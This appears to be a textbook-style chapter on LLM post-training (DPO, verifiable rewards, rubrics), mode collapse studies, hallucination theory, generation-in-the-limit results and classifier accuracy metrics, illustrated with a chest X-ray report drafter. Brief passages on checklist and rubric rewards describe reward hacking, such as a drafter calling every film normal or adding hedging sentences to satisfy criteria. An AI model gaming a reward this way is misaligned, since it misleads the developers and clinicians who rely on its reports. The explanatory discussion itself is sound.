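Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found that the exact solution offers a shortcut, which they named direct preference optimisation, or DPO. They rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the two models:

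*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The last term is the same for every answer to a request. Since people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, it cancels, and the intractable sum *Z* disappears with it. What remains is an ordinary cross-entropy loss on pairs, where *y*_w is the answer the rater preferred and *y*_l the other:

−log σ(β log(π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*))).

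In the example with accurate rewards, the probability of the first sentence rose from 0.5 to about 0.605, and that of the false one fell from 0.2 to about 0.033. Each sentence has a ratio of new probability to old, and half the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios is 1. This equals the difference in reward that the example started with, so the generator's probabilities contain a reward model.

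Developers can run DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling new answers during training. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, it matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning method on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable. DPO removes the separate scorer but still learns from the raters' choices, so a preference among raters for familiar wording affects it in the same way.

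### Checkable results and rubrics

For some requests, software can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running tests on a program. Developers can sample several answers, check each one, and train the model to make the ones that pass more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it doesn't need raters or a learned reward model.

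The check still covers only part of what people want. Developers could reward a report drafter for each of twelve findings that its draft and a radiologist both mark as present or both mark as absent. This reward would ignore the size of a collapsed lung and which side it is on. If the average film had two of the twelve findings, a drafter that called every film normal would average ten points out of twelve without using the image. Developers would also need a rule for findings that a report doesn't mention. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, which introduced the twelve-finding checklist, is about how that choice affects the apparent benefit of training.

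When no program can check an answer, developers may use a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs, marks each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form of this method in which people wrote only the judging instructions and a language model made the comparisons.

A rubric can list the qualities that matter, such as the side and size of a finding, but its wording creates new loopholes. "A small pneumothorax cannot be excluded" might satisfy a criterion that the report should address pneumothorax, even if the model adds that sentence to every report. Another criterion could penalise such hedging, but the person writing it would have to think of the problem first.

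In theory, a pass-or-fail check should reduce variety less than a reward model does, because all passing answers get the same reward and the exact solution keeps their original ratios. But if developers leave out the penalty, every mixture of passing answers gets the same reward, so nothing in the objective preserves the original one. Answers that the model happens to sample more often early on then get more reinforcement. Narrowing does occur under this kind of training, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) connects it with training for too long.

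*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats repetitive output as a possible sign of reward hacking. It recommends tracking three quantities during training: the entropy of the responses, the share of unique word sequences, and the spread of the rewards. If all three fall together, the model is probably collapsing onto a few answers.

### Experiments on lost variety

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few likely answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) were among the first to study it at each stage of training, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only on demonstrations, but produced less varied outputs.

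Zhang and colleagues later measured the loss of variety in Tulu 3, a family of language models whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. They asked these copies for the same content repeatedly and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 for texts with very similar content and near 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers' variety score is one minus the average similarity, as a percentage. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the score fell from 22.5% after pretraining to 5.3% after DPO. Training on demonstrations, which came between those two stages, accounts for part of the fall.

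*Artificial Hivemind* extends the question to many models and to real user requests. Jiang and colleagues gathered 26,070 open-ended requests from chatbot logs and ran 100 of them on more than 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

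Different models' answers also resembled each other, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two main groups in a two-dimensional plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

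Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the main measurement but dispute what it means. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors on twelve topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. They object to using answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style. They consider it fairer to compare against pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though much less than the original comparison implied.

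To avoid using embeddings, they had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original project, while the weaver appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively. One idea dominated, and many others appeared rarely. Much of that variety came from answers that gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that committed to one, 85.1% used the river.

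Neither team has a reliable human baseline. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people given the same prompt might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not report it as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. The Tulu comparison partly avoids this problem by measuring a model against its earlier version. It shows that post-training reduced variety, but not whether the model had the right amount of variety before.

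Fine-tuning does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as outputs that are more similar to one another than a target's outputs are. By that standard, some models are too varied. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had no built-in tendency to increase or reduce variety, and could bring a model closer to the target whether it started with too little variety or too much.

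The kind of variety lost may also matter more than the amount. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025) found that preference training reduced variety of form, such as sentence structure, but preserved variety of content. This seems to conflict with the prevalence of the river metaphor. The two results come from different tasks and measures, and similarity scores can't resolve the disagreement because embeddings reflect both wording and ideas.

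### Recovering variety

Changing how the software draws tokens has had little effect so far. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which its developers designed to increase variety, at a temperature of 2. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs of responses still had similarities above 0.8. In one version of their paper, they conclude that solutions must come from training, while in another they more cautiously present training as one part of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little reason to give up on changes made while a model is in use, especially since an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, found no sign that min-p increases variety.

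Researchers tested five rewordings of the request. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five raised the embedding measures of variety. Among the answers a labelling model could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the researchers did not establish whether the answers were any good.

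Verbalized Sampling, the method that gave its paper its name, asks for several answers at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that the most likely single joke is always the same one, whereas the most likely list of five contains different jokes. In tests across several commercial and open models, average variety scores were:

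| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

The values in the last column are 1.6 to 2.1 times those in the first, as *Verbalized Sampling* reports in its abstract. But a plain list accounts for most of this improvement, including nearly nine tenths of the gain for jokes. For stories, human judges saw almost no benefit from a plain list. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.76 with a plain list, compared with a baseline of 2.74, and 3.06 with the list that included probabilities.

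*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also compared the method with simply asking for all the answers, and found that the method did about as well or worse. When models could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities changed the coverage score by +1.3 or +7.2 points for Llama 8B and by −5.5 or +0.5 points for GPT-4o, depending on where the instruction appeared. Asking for more than one answer seems to be the reliable part of the method.

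Results with Verbalized Sampling nevertheless suggest that most of the variety missing after post-training can be recovered. On the Tulu model after DPO, the method raised the diversity score from 5.3% to about 15%, two thirds of the pretrained model's level. It takes more computing time, and quality fell as the lists of answers grew longer.

Developers can also act earlier. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several ways to do so, including training on varied but valid outputs, keeping rare, high-quality answers when selecting preference data, and rewarding novelty as well as usefulness.

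### When one answer is best

Developers often want less variety. If the drafter reports a collapsed lung in some drafts for a film and reports none in others, a model that always gave the true finding would be less varied and much better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that very varied output can be random and unhelpful. Even where several wordings are acceptable, a hospital may prefer a single house style that its doctors can read quickly.

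A variety score alone cannot show whether training has made a model's answers better or worse. One such score is the effective number of answers, the exponential of the entropy, which equals three when three answers are equally likely. In the earlier example, it starts at 2.8. Training with accurate rewards lowers it to 2.2, entirely by making the false sentence rare. The raters' preference for familiar wording then lowers it to 1.7, mostly by making a true sentence less likely. The two drops are similar in size, but only the first improves the reports.

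A developer therefore has to know which answers are acceptable before deciding whether output has become too narrow. Answers about the collapsed lung should agree on the finding but can differ in wording. When a user asks for ten campaign slogans or research ideas, repetition defeats the purpose. Chakraborty and Ma established that returning several answers is an advantage when a model is scored on its best one, but repetition weakens that advantage because near-copies usually succeed or fail together.

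### Revising a request over several turns

All of the training described so far changes the model's weights, which affects everyone who later uses it. A user can also refine an answer during a conversation. For example, a radiologist might ask for a report, add that the patient had a chest drain removed that morning, and then ask for a shorter version. Her messages don't change the weights, but they become part of the text the model uses to write its next draft, so their effect normally ends with the conversation.

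Preference training draws on the judgements of many raters, none of whom knew about this patient's drain. A user refining an answer can supply such facts and state her own taste where raters disagreed. She can also ask for a different answer. In the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments, asking a model for another joke on each turn raised the variety score from 30.0% to 57.6%, but asking for another poem raised it only from 11.4% to 14.9%.

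Models can perform worse in long conversations, however. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations with 15 language models on six generation tasks. The models received the full request either in a single message or gradually over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. The models lost some of their ability to do the tasks, but most of the decline was in reliability. Models that went wrong early in a conversation tended not to recover.

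Such failures are plausible because the model's earlier drafts stay in the conversation and influence each new one. If its first report assumed that a tube was still in place, that assumption remains in the text even after the user corrects it, and the model has to give the correction more weight than its own words.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, attributing the decline to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. The paper's method for addressing that gap substantially reduced the decline across several models. This supports its explanation, at least in part, because a model that lacked the ability would gain little from clearer information about the user's intent. Whichever explanation is right, users will still experience the same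 failure unless the product includes the remedy.

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure may not hold for current systems. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which examines how a conversation's history affects later turns, cites several attempts to fix the problem. One resets the conversation at points based on the model's uncertainty. Another trains the model on checkable results and rewards it both for accurate answers and for holding back from answering.

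## Is producing a valid answer harder than recognising one?

The yes/no software has two possible outputs. A drafter that writes 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are far too many sensible ones to list. If a radiologist could choose between two equally good wordings at each of 50 points in a report, there would be 2⁵⁰ acceptable reports, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer printing a million of them per second would need about 36 years to print them all. There are at least as many harmful reports, because changing "right" to "left" turns any acceptable report on a right-sided collapse into a harmful one. Adding a rib fracture that the patient doesn't have produces another.

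Developers therefore cannot give a drafter a list of permitted reports or compare its drafts with a list of forbidden ones, so a person or a program has to judge each draft. For learning systems, whether judging is easier than producing depends on what the generator has to produce, and researchers have proved results in both directions. Judging often seems easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one.

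### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, link a language model's false statements to mistakes in a classification task they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The classifier has to label each text as valid or not. Half of its test cases come from the training distribution, which they assume contains only valid texts. The other half come from *E*, with every error equally likely.

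Any language model can do this, because it gives each text a probability. The rule is to accept a text if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. Let err be the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, and err_iiv the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the rule gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

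Half the cases are valid and half are errors, so 2 · err_iiv equals the share of valid cases the rule rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|. If the rule accepts 5% of the errors, the model must therefore produce those errors more than 5% of the time.
- If the rule rejects 20% of the valid cases, the model also gives about 20% of its probability to rejected texts, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, since there are |*V*| of them with at most 1/|*E*| each. The rest goes to errors.

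Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes err_iiv 1/2. The rule accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which exceeds the bound by less than 1/100,000.

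The gap between producing and recognising a valid answer closes when a question has only two answers. For questions with exactly one right answer out of *C*, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ. The generator's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any model of its type could achieve. This multiplier is 1 for two answers, as in "collapsed lung?", and approaches 2 as the number of answers grows.

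This version also covers models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. A report drafter would have a similar problem if its network shrank every X-ray so much that the thin line of a collapsed lung disappeared.

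### Facts that appear only once

Most facts fall somewhere between the unseen birthday and Einstein's in how well known they are. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how much probability falls on facts that a model has never seen. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

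Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern a birthday mentioned only once. About 20% of future birthday statements will then concern birthdays missing from the data. A calibrated model will make statements about missing birthdays roughly as often as real text does, but nothing in its training data distinguishes each true date from the 364 false ones. It will therefore get about 20% of its birthday statements wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

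The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so the answers follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. The third term is about 0.90 for 10,000 examples, which reduces the bound to almost nothing, but it falls to 0.12 for a million and 0.005 for a billion. The bound is therefore informative mainly at the scale of web text. At that scale it is also close to the best possible, because a calibrated model can have an error rate of roughly the singleton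 rate.

The argument does not apply to every kind of fact. Book and article titles usually appear many times on the web, and arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause mistakes about either. Yet language models became notorious for inventing references, so those errors must have other causes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it learns.

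A system that drafts radiology reports may have to state some facts that the film shows and others that it doesn't. Radiologists may compare a film with an earlier one and write "unchanged since 3 March", but the current film doesn't show that date. If 30% of the training reports include such a date, a calibrated drafter that sees only the current film will include one in about 30% of its reports, and most of those dates will be wrong. A collapsed lung does show on the film, so the drafter can learn to detect it.

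### Testing the assumptions

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. If a model gives the texts above the threshold less total probability than they have in the training distribution, then multiplying their probabilities by the same factor, slightly above one, and rescaling the rest would lower the cross-entropy loss. The size of δ is the slope of the loss as this factor changes, so a model with a large δ could easily be improved.

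There is less direct evidence. Both papers reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, which concerns the facts in freely generated text. The test would be hard to set up for whole radiology reports, because the threshold depends on the number of possible errors.

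Without calibration, the bound gives no information. A model that always names the same wrong date for the unseen birthday and a model that always says "I don't know" both have a δ of 1 and a bound of 0, although the first is always wrong and the second never is. The theorem therefore applies to base models, meaning models after pretraining alone, and leaves open how far post-training can reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system with a calculator and a fixed database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else. They attribute the persistence of hallucinations largely to grading that rewards guessing.

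Another assumption is that every error is equally likely to appear in the Is-It-Valid test. Real generators make some errors much more often than others. Suppose a film has one valid report and a million false ones, and a drafter writes the valid report half the time and one particular false report the other half. The rule accepts only those two. It misjudges one of the million false reports, so err_iiv is 1/2,000,000, δ is 0 and the bound is 0, even though the drafter is wrong half the time. If testers gave the rule only this drafter's reports, it would accept them all and be wrong about half of them.

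The inequality therefore works in one direction only. Poor recognition implies frequent errors in a calibrated generator, but a generator can have an excellent Is-It-Valid score and still make very frequent errors. The theorem's classifier is the generator itself, with a threshold applied to its probabilities. A separate classifier trained on its own labelled examples might do much better on X-rays, although it could do no better on a birthday missing from the training data.

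Kalai and colleagues acknowledge further limitations. They count a text as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a report with one wrong measurement counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. They also leave out errors that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as misreading a question about phones that was meant to be about landlines. A drafter that does not know why the doctor ordered the X-ray could make such errors.

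### Generating without knowing the whole set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask less of a generator. It has to produce new valid texts, but it can choose which ones. They call any set of texts a language, and describe a game between a generator and an adversary:

1. The adversary secretly chooses one language from a list of candidates. The list may be infinite, and each language on it contains infinitely many texts.
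2. The adversary shows the generator texts from the chosen language one at a time, in any order, and has to include every text eventually.
3. After each example, the generator outputs a text of its own. Nobody tells it whether the text is valid.

The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the chosen language and are new. Researchers call this generation in the limit. In an older version, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner has to name the language instead. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for some simple families of languages.

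Numbers can stand in for texts. Suppose the candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers that run upwards forever, with or without a first number. Once the adversary has shown 10 and 14, the generator can safely answer 18, 22, 26 and so on, because every candidate containing 10 and 14 also contains those numbers.

Naming the sequence is much harder. Suppose the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "all numbers from 0 up", since that could be the right answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all numbers from −1 up". It then shows −2, and the process repeats forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer was "all whole numbers", but the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

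Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even an infinite one. The obvious method, starting with the first candidate and moving to the next whenever an example contradicts it, can fail. If a candidate listed before the true language contains all of that language plus other texts, no example will ever contradict it, so the generator could keep producing those other texts forever.

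Their method looks for "critical" candidates, which fit all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits them. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language on the list, and the examples eventually rule out each one that does not contain it. From then on, the true language is always critical, and any critical candidate further down the list lies inside it. At each step, the generator considers one more candidate and produces a text from the last critical one it has found, so its texts are eventually always valid.

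The generator cannot detect that it has reached this stage, and neither can an observer. In general, no fixed number of examples is enough for a user to start trusting the outputs. If the list of candidates is finite, however, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number is enough, whichever candidate is the true one.

### Where generation and prediction come apart

Naming the right set is a stricter test than most classifiers face, since a classifier only has to label most cases correctly. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, therefore compare generation with the usual mathematical standards for prediction. They distinguish three kinds of generation by what the required number of examples may depend on:

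- In uniform generation, one fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every set in the collection.
- In non-uniform generation, the number may depend on which set is the true one, but not on the order of the examples.
- In generation in the limit, it may depend on both.

One standard for prediction is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. The learner sees random examples, each labelled as inside or outside the true set. A collection of sets is PAC learnable if a fixed number of examples almost always leads to a classifier with few errors, whichever set is true and whatever distribution the examples come from. A stricter standard, online learnability, lets an adversary choose the examples one at a time and requires the share of wrong predictions to fall toward zero.

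A collection can allow uniform generation without being PAC learnable. Take all the sets that consist of every even number plus finitely many odd ones, a small variation on an example in the proof. A generator can give a new even number each time and always be right, even before it sees any examples. A classifier has to decide which odd numbers belong, and these need not follow any pattern. Suppose its test cases come from 2,000 odd numbers, about half of them in the set, and its training examples cover 1,000 of them. It can memorise those but must guess the rest, so it will be wrong about 25% of the time. With 2 million odd numbers, the same 1,000 examples would leave it wrong nearly half the time, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every set in the collection.

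Producing a valid answer can also be harder than recognising one. Li, Raman and Tewari divide the positive numbers into blocks of increasing length: 1, then 2 and 3, then 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Each set in their collection contains one block, together with either all the even negative numbers or all the odd ones. A classifier can learn any of these sets with at most two mistakes. It answers "no" to positive numbers until a mistake reveals the block, and "no" to negative numbers until a mistake reveals whether the set contains the even or the odd ones. A generator, however, might first see all the numbers in a block of a million. Any new member must then be negative, but the examples don't show whether it should be even or odd. Blocks can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of examples is always enough, and uniform generation is impossible.

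The second example is a weaker separation than the first because non-uniform generation is still possible. One more example would be a negative number, which would settle the question. Non-uniform generation is possible for every countable collection of sets. Part of the classifier's advantage in the second example also comes from its labels, since it receives labelled members and non-members, while the generator receives only members and no feedback.

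Adding one set to a collection never makes a PAC-learnable collection unlearnable, but it can make generation harder. If every set contains all the numbers up to zero and any selection of positive numbers, a generator can always choose a number below zero. Once the set of all positive numbers is added to the collection, that choice may be wrong, because the new set has no numbers below zero. Li, Raman and Tewari prove that the enlarged collection does not allow even non-uniform generation.

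### Validity and breadth

A system can generate from a language without identifying it, and this is compatible with the Is-It-Valid bound because the two results require different amounts of coverage. The even-number generator never has to produce an odd number, but a calibrated language model has to give rare facts about as much probability as they have in its training distribution.

The bound reflects this difference. Suppose again that 20% of birthday statements concern birthdays missing from the training data, and that a model states only birthdays it has seen. It makes no errors because it leaves out the other 20% of statements. But it gives the texts it accepts a total probability of 1, whereas they account for only 0.8 of the distribution, so δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ lowers the bound from about 0.2 to about 0.

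Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed a similar trade-off in their method. Early in the game, the generator draws on candidates that are too large and produces invalid texts, much like hallucinations. Later it uses smaller and smaller candidates, so its outputs are valid but may come from a narrow part of the language. They asked whether a generator could avoid this narrowing.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study generators trained on random draws from the true language. They call a generator consistent if, as the training set grows, the chance that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid text goes to one. They prove that, for most collections of languages, no method can achieve both with a large class of generators, including those that predict the next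 token. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently established a related trade-off in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

The evenly spaced sequences help show why. Suppose a generator has seen many consecutive numbers, the lowest of which is −5. The sequence might start there, in which case outputting −6 would be wrong, or it might continue downward without end, in which case a generator that can't output −6 would miss valid numbers. A generator that could always output exactly the right numbers would in effect have identified the sequence, which Gold's argument rules out.

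Under this extremely strict definition of validity, a generator fails if it gives any false text a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every text some probability, so they will always hallucinate occasionally, though perhaps very rarely. Such a model has full breadth but fails the consistency requirement, whether it produces a falsehood in every second report or in one in a billion. The impossibility result therefore doesn't determine how often a real drafter must be wrong.

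Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and breadth become compatible for any countable collection of languages if the training data also include texts labelled as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide these negative examples, reducing hallucinations without losing too much variety. But their theorem assumes that the labels are correct, and preference training can reward false statements and reduce variety.

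A report drafter can do without alternative wordings, but it cannot ensure a valid report by including only high-confidence findings, because a report that omits a collapsed lung is not valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a closer case, in which a generator must eventually complete prompts it has never seen, as a drafter must with each new film. In the version by Li, Raman and Tewari, the generator first has to see enough examples for a particular prompt. Even then, if there are infinitely many possible prompts, a collection with just two candidates can make uniform generation impossible.

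### Experiments on judging and producing

Developers can get better output from a poor generator by sampling drafts until a model that is good at judging accepts one. Suppose one draft in ten is acceptable. With a perfect judge, this would take ten drafts on average. But suppose the judge accepts 10% of bad drafts and rejects 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones. Half of the accepted drafts are then bad, so a judge that is right 90% of the time may not be good enough.

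Language models may also be worse at judging than at producing. This possibility is part of the "generative AI paradox", the proposal by West and colleagues (2023) that a model's ability to produce something can exceed its ability to understand it. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues tested four language models on answering general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection and on evaluating answers. The models did worse at evaluating. This is surprising because guessing whether an answer is right or wrong would succeed about half the time, while guessing the answer to a trivia question would almost never succeed.

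The models sometimes evaluated an answer correctly when they lacked the knowledge to answer the question themselves. Oh and colleagues treat these cases as a reason to doubt the evaluations rather than as evidence of skill. A model could evaluate an answer correctly by luck, or by relying on a feature such as a confident tone, and might then fail on a different set of answers.

However, Kalai and Vempala cite several studies from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers detected a model's false statements from its internal activity, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. These findings are compatible with the TriviaQA result, because a model's internal activity may contain information about an error without that information affecting its written verdict. They also fit the theory of calibration, since a model trained only to match its training text may produce a false statement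 even when it has enough information to recognise it as false.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each looked like an ordinary answer, but comparing them is enough to show that at least two were false. This method would miss an error the model repeated every time.

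Some newer models do part of the checking before they answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The four models in the TriviaQA experiment predate R1, and the gap between their answers and their evaluations may not appear in models that reason this way, though a single puzzle is weak evidence about judging in general.

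## What does accuracy tell us about a classifier?

Accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that match the labels. Raschka points out that any two evaluators using the same labels and measure will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions. But a medical classifier with high accuracy can still miss many sick patients, and accuracy depends on labels that are sometimes wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

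Suppose 10,000 people have a chest X-ray and 1% of them have a collapsed lung. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90% of the collapsed lungs. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly clears 95% of the people without one. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correctly cleared | 9,900 |
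| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 94.95%. A program that answered "no" to every film would score 99% without finding any collapsed lungs. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives the same warning about screening for any rare condition.

This happens because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the condition is. Here it equals 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 95%, or 94.95%. If the software missed all 100 collapsed lungs, its accuracy would fall only to 94.05%. Evaluators therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately.

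A doctor looking at a flagged film wants to know how likely this patient is to have a collapsed lung. That is the positive predictive value, 90/585, or 15.4%. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, even if the software itself does not change:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 94.95% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 81.8% |

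Test sets often contain more cases of a disease, or more obvious ones, than a hospital normally sees. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used CT scans to establish which patients had a collapsed lung, so it excluded everyone who had only an X-ray. According to the paper, this probably favoured severe cases, and the prevalence may not match routine practice. The measured sensitivity could also be higher than the software would achieve in routine use, since severe collapses are presumably easier to see.

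### Thresholds and calibration

Lowering the cutoff, or threshold, that turns a score into a yes catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. With invented figures for the same 10,000 people, three thresholds might give:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 85% | 3 | 1,485 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 10 | 495 | 94.95% |
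| 0.8 | 70% | 99% | 30 | 99 | 98.7% |

Accuracy is highest at the highest threshold, and would be higher still if the classifier never flagged anyone, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose one miss is as bad as *c* false alarms. Never flagging anyone does the least harm only if *c* is below about 1.4. The 0.8 threshold does the least harm when *c* is between about 1.4 and 20, the 0.5 threshold when it is between about 20 and 141, and the 0.2 threshold when it is higher. The test data can't determine *c*, because it is a judgement about what happens to patients after a miss or a false alarm.

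To compare scorers without choosing a threshold, evaluators plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in cancer medicine, explains that a scorer with an AUC of 0.5 cannot tell the two groups apart and one with an AUC of 1.0 separates them perfectly. Straight lines through the three points above give an AUC of about 0.97, yet at the middle threshold 85% of the flagged people do not have a collapsed lung.

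The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the software divided every score by ten, its AUC would stay the same, but a patient with an 80% risk would appear to have an 8% risk. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated scorer gives 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them have the condition.

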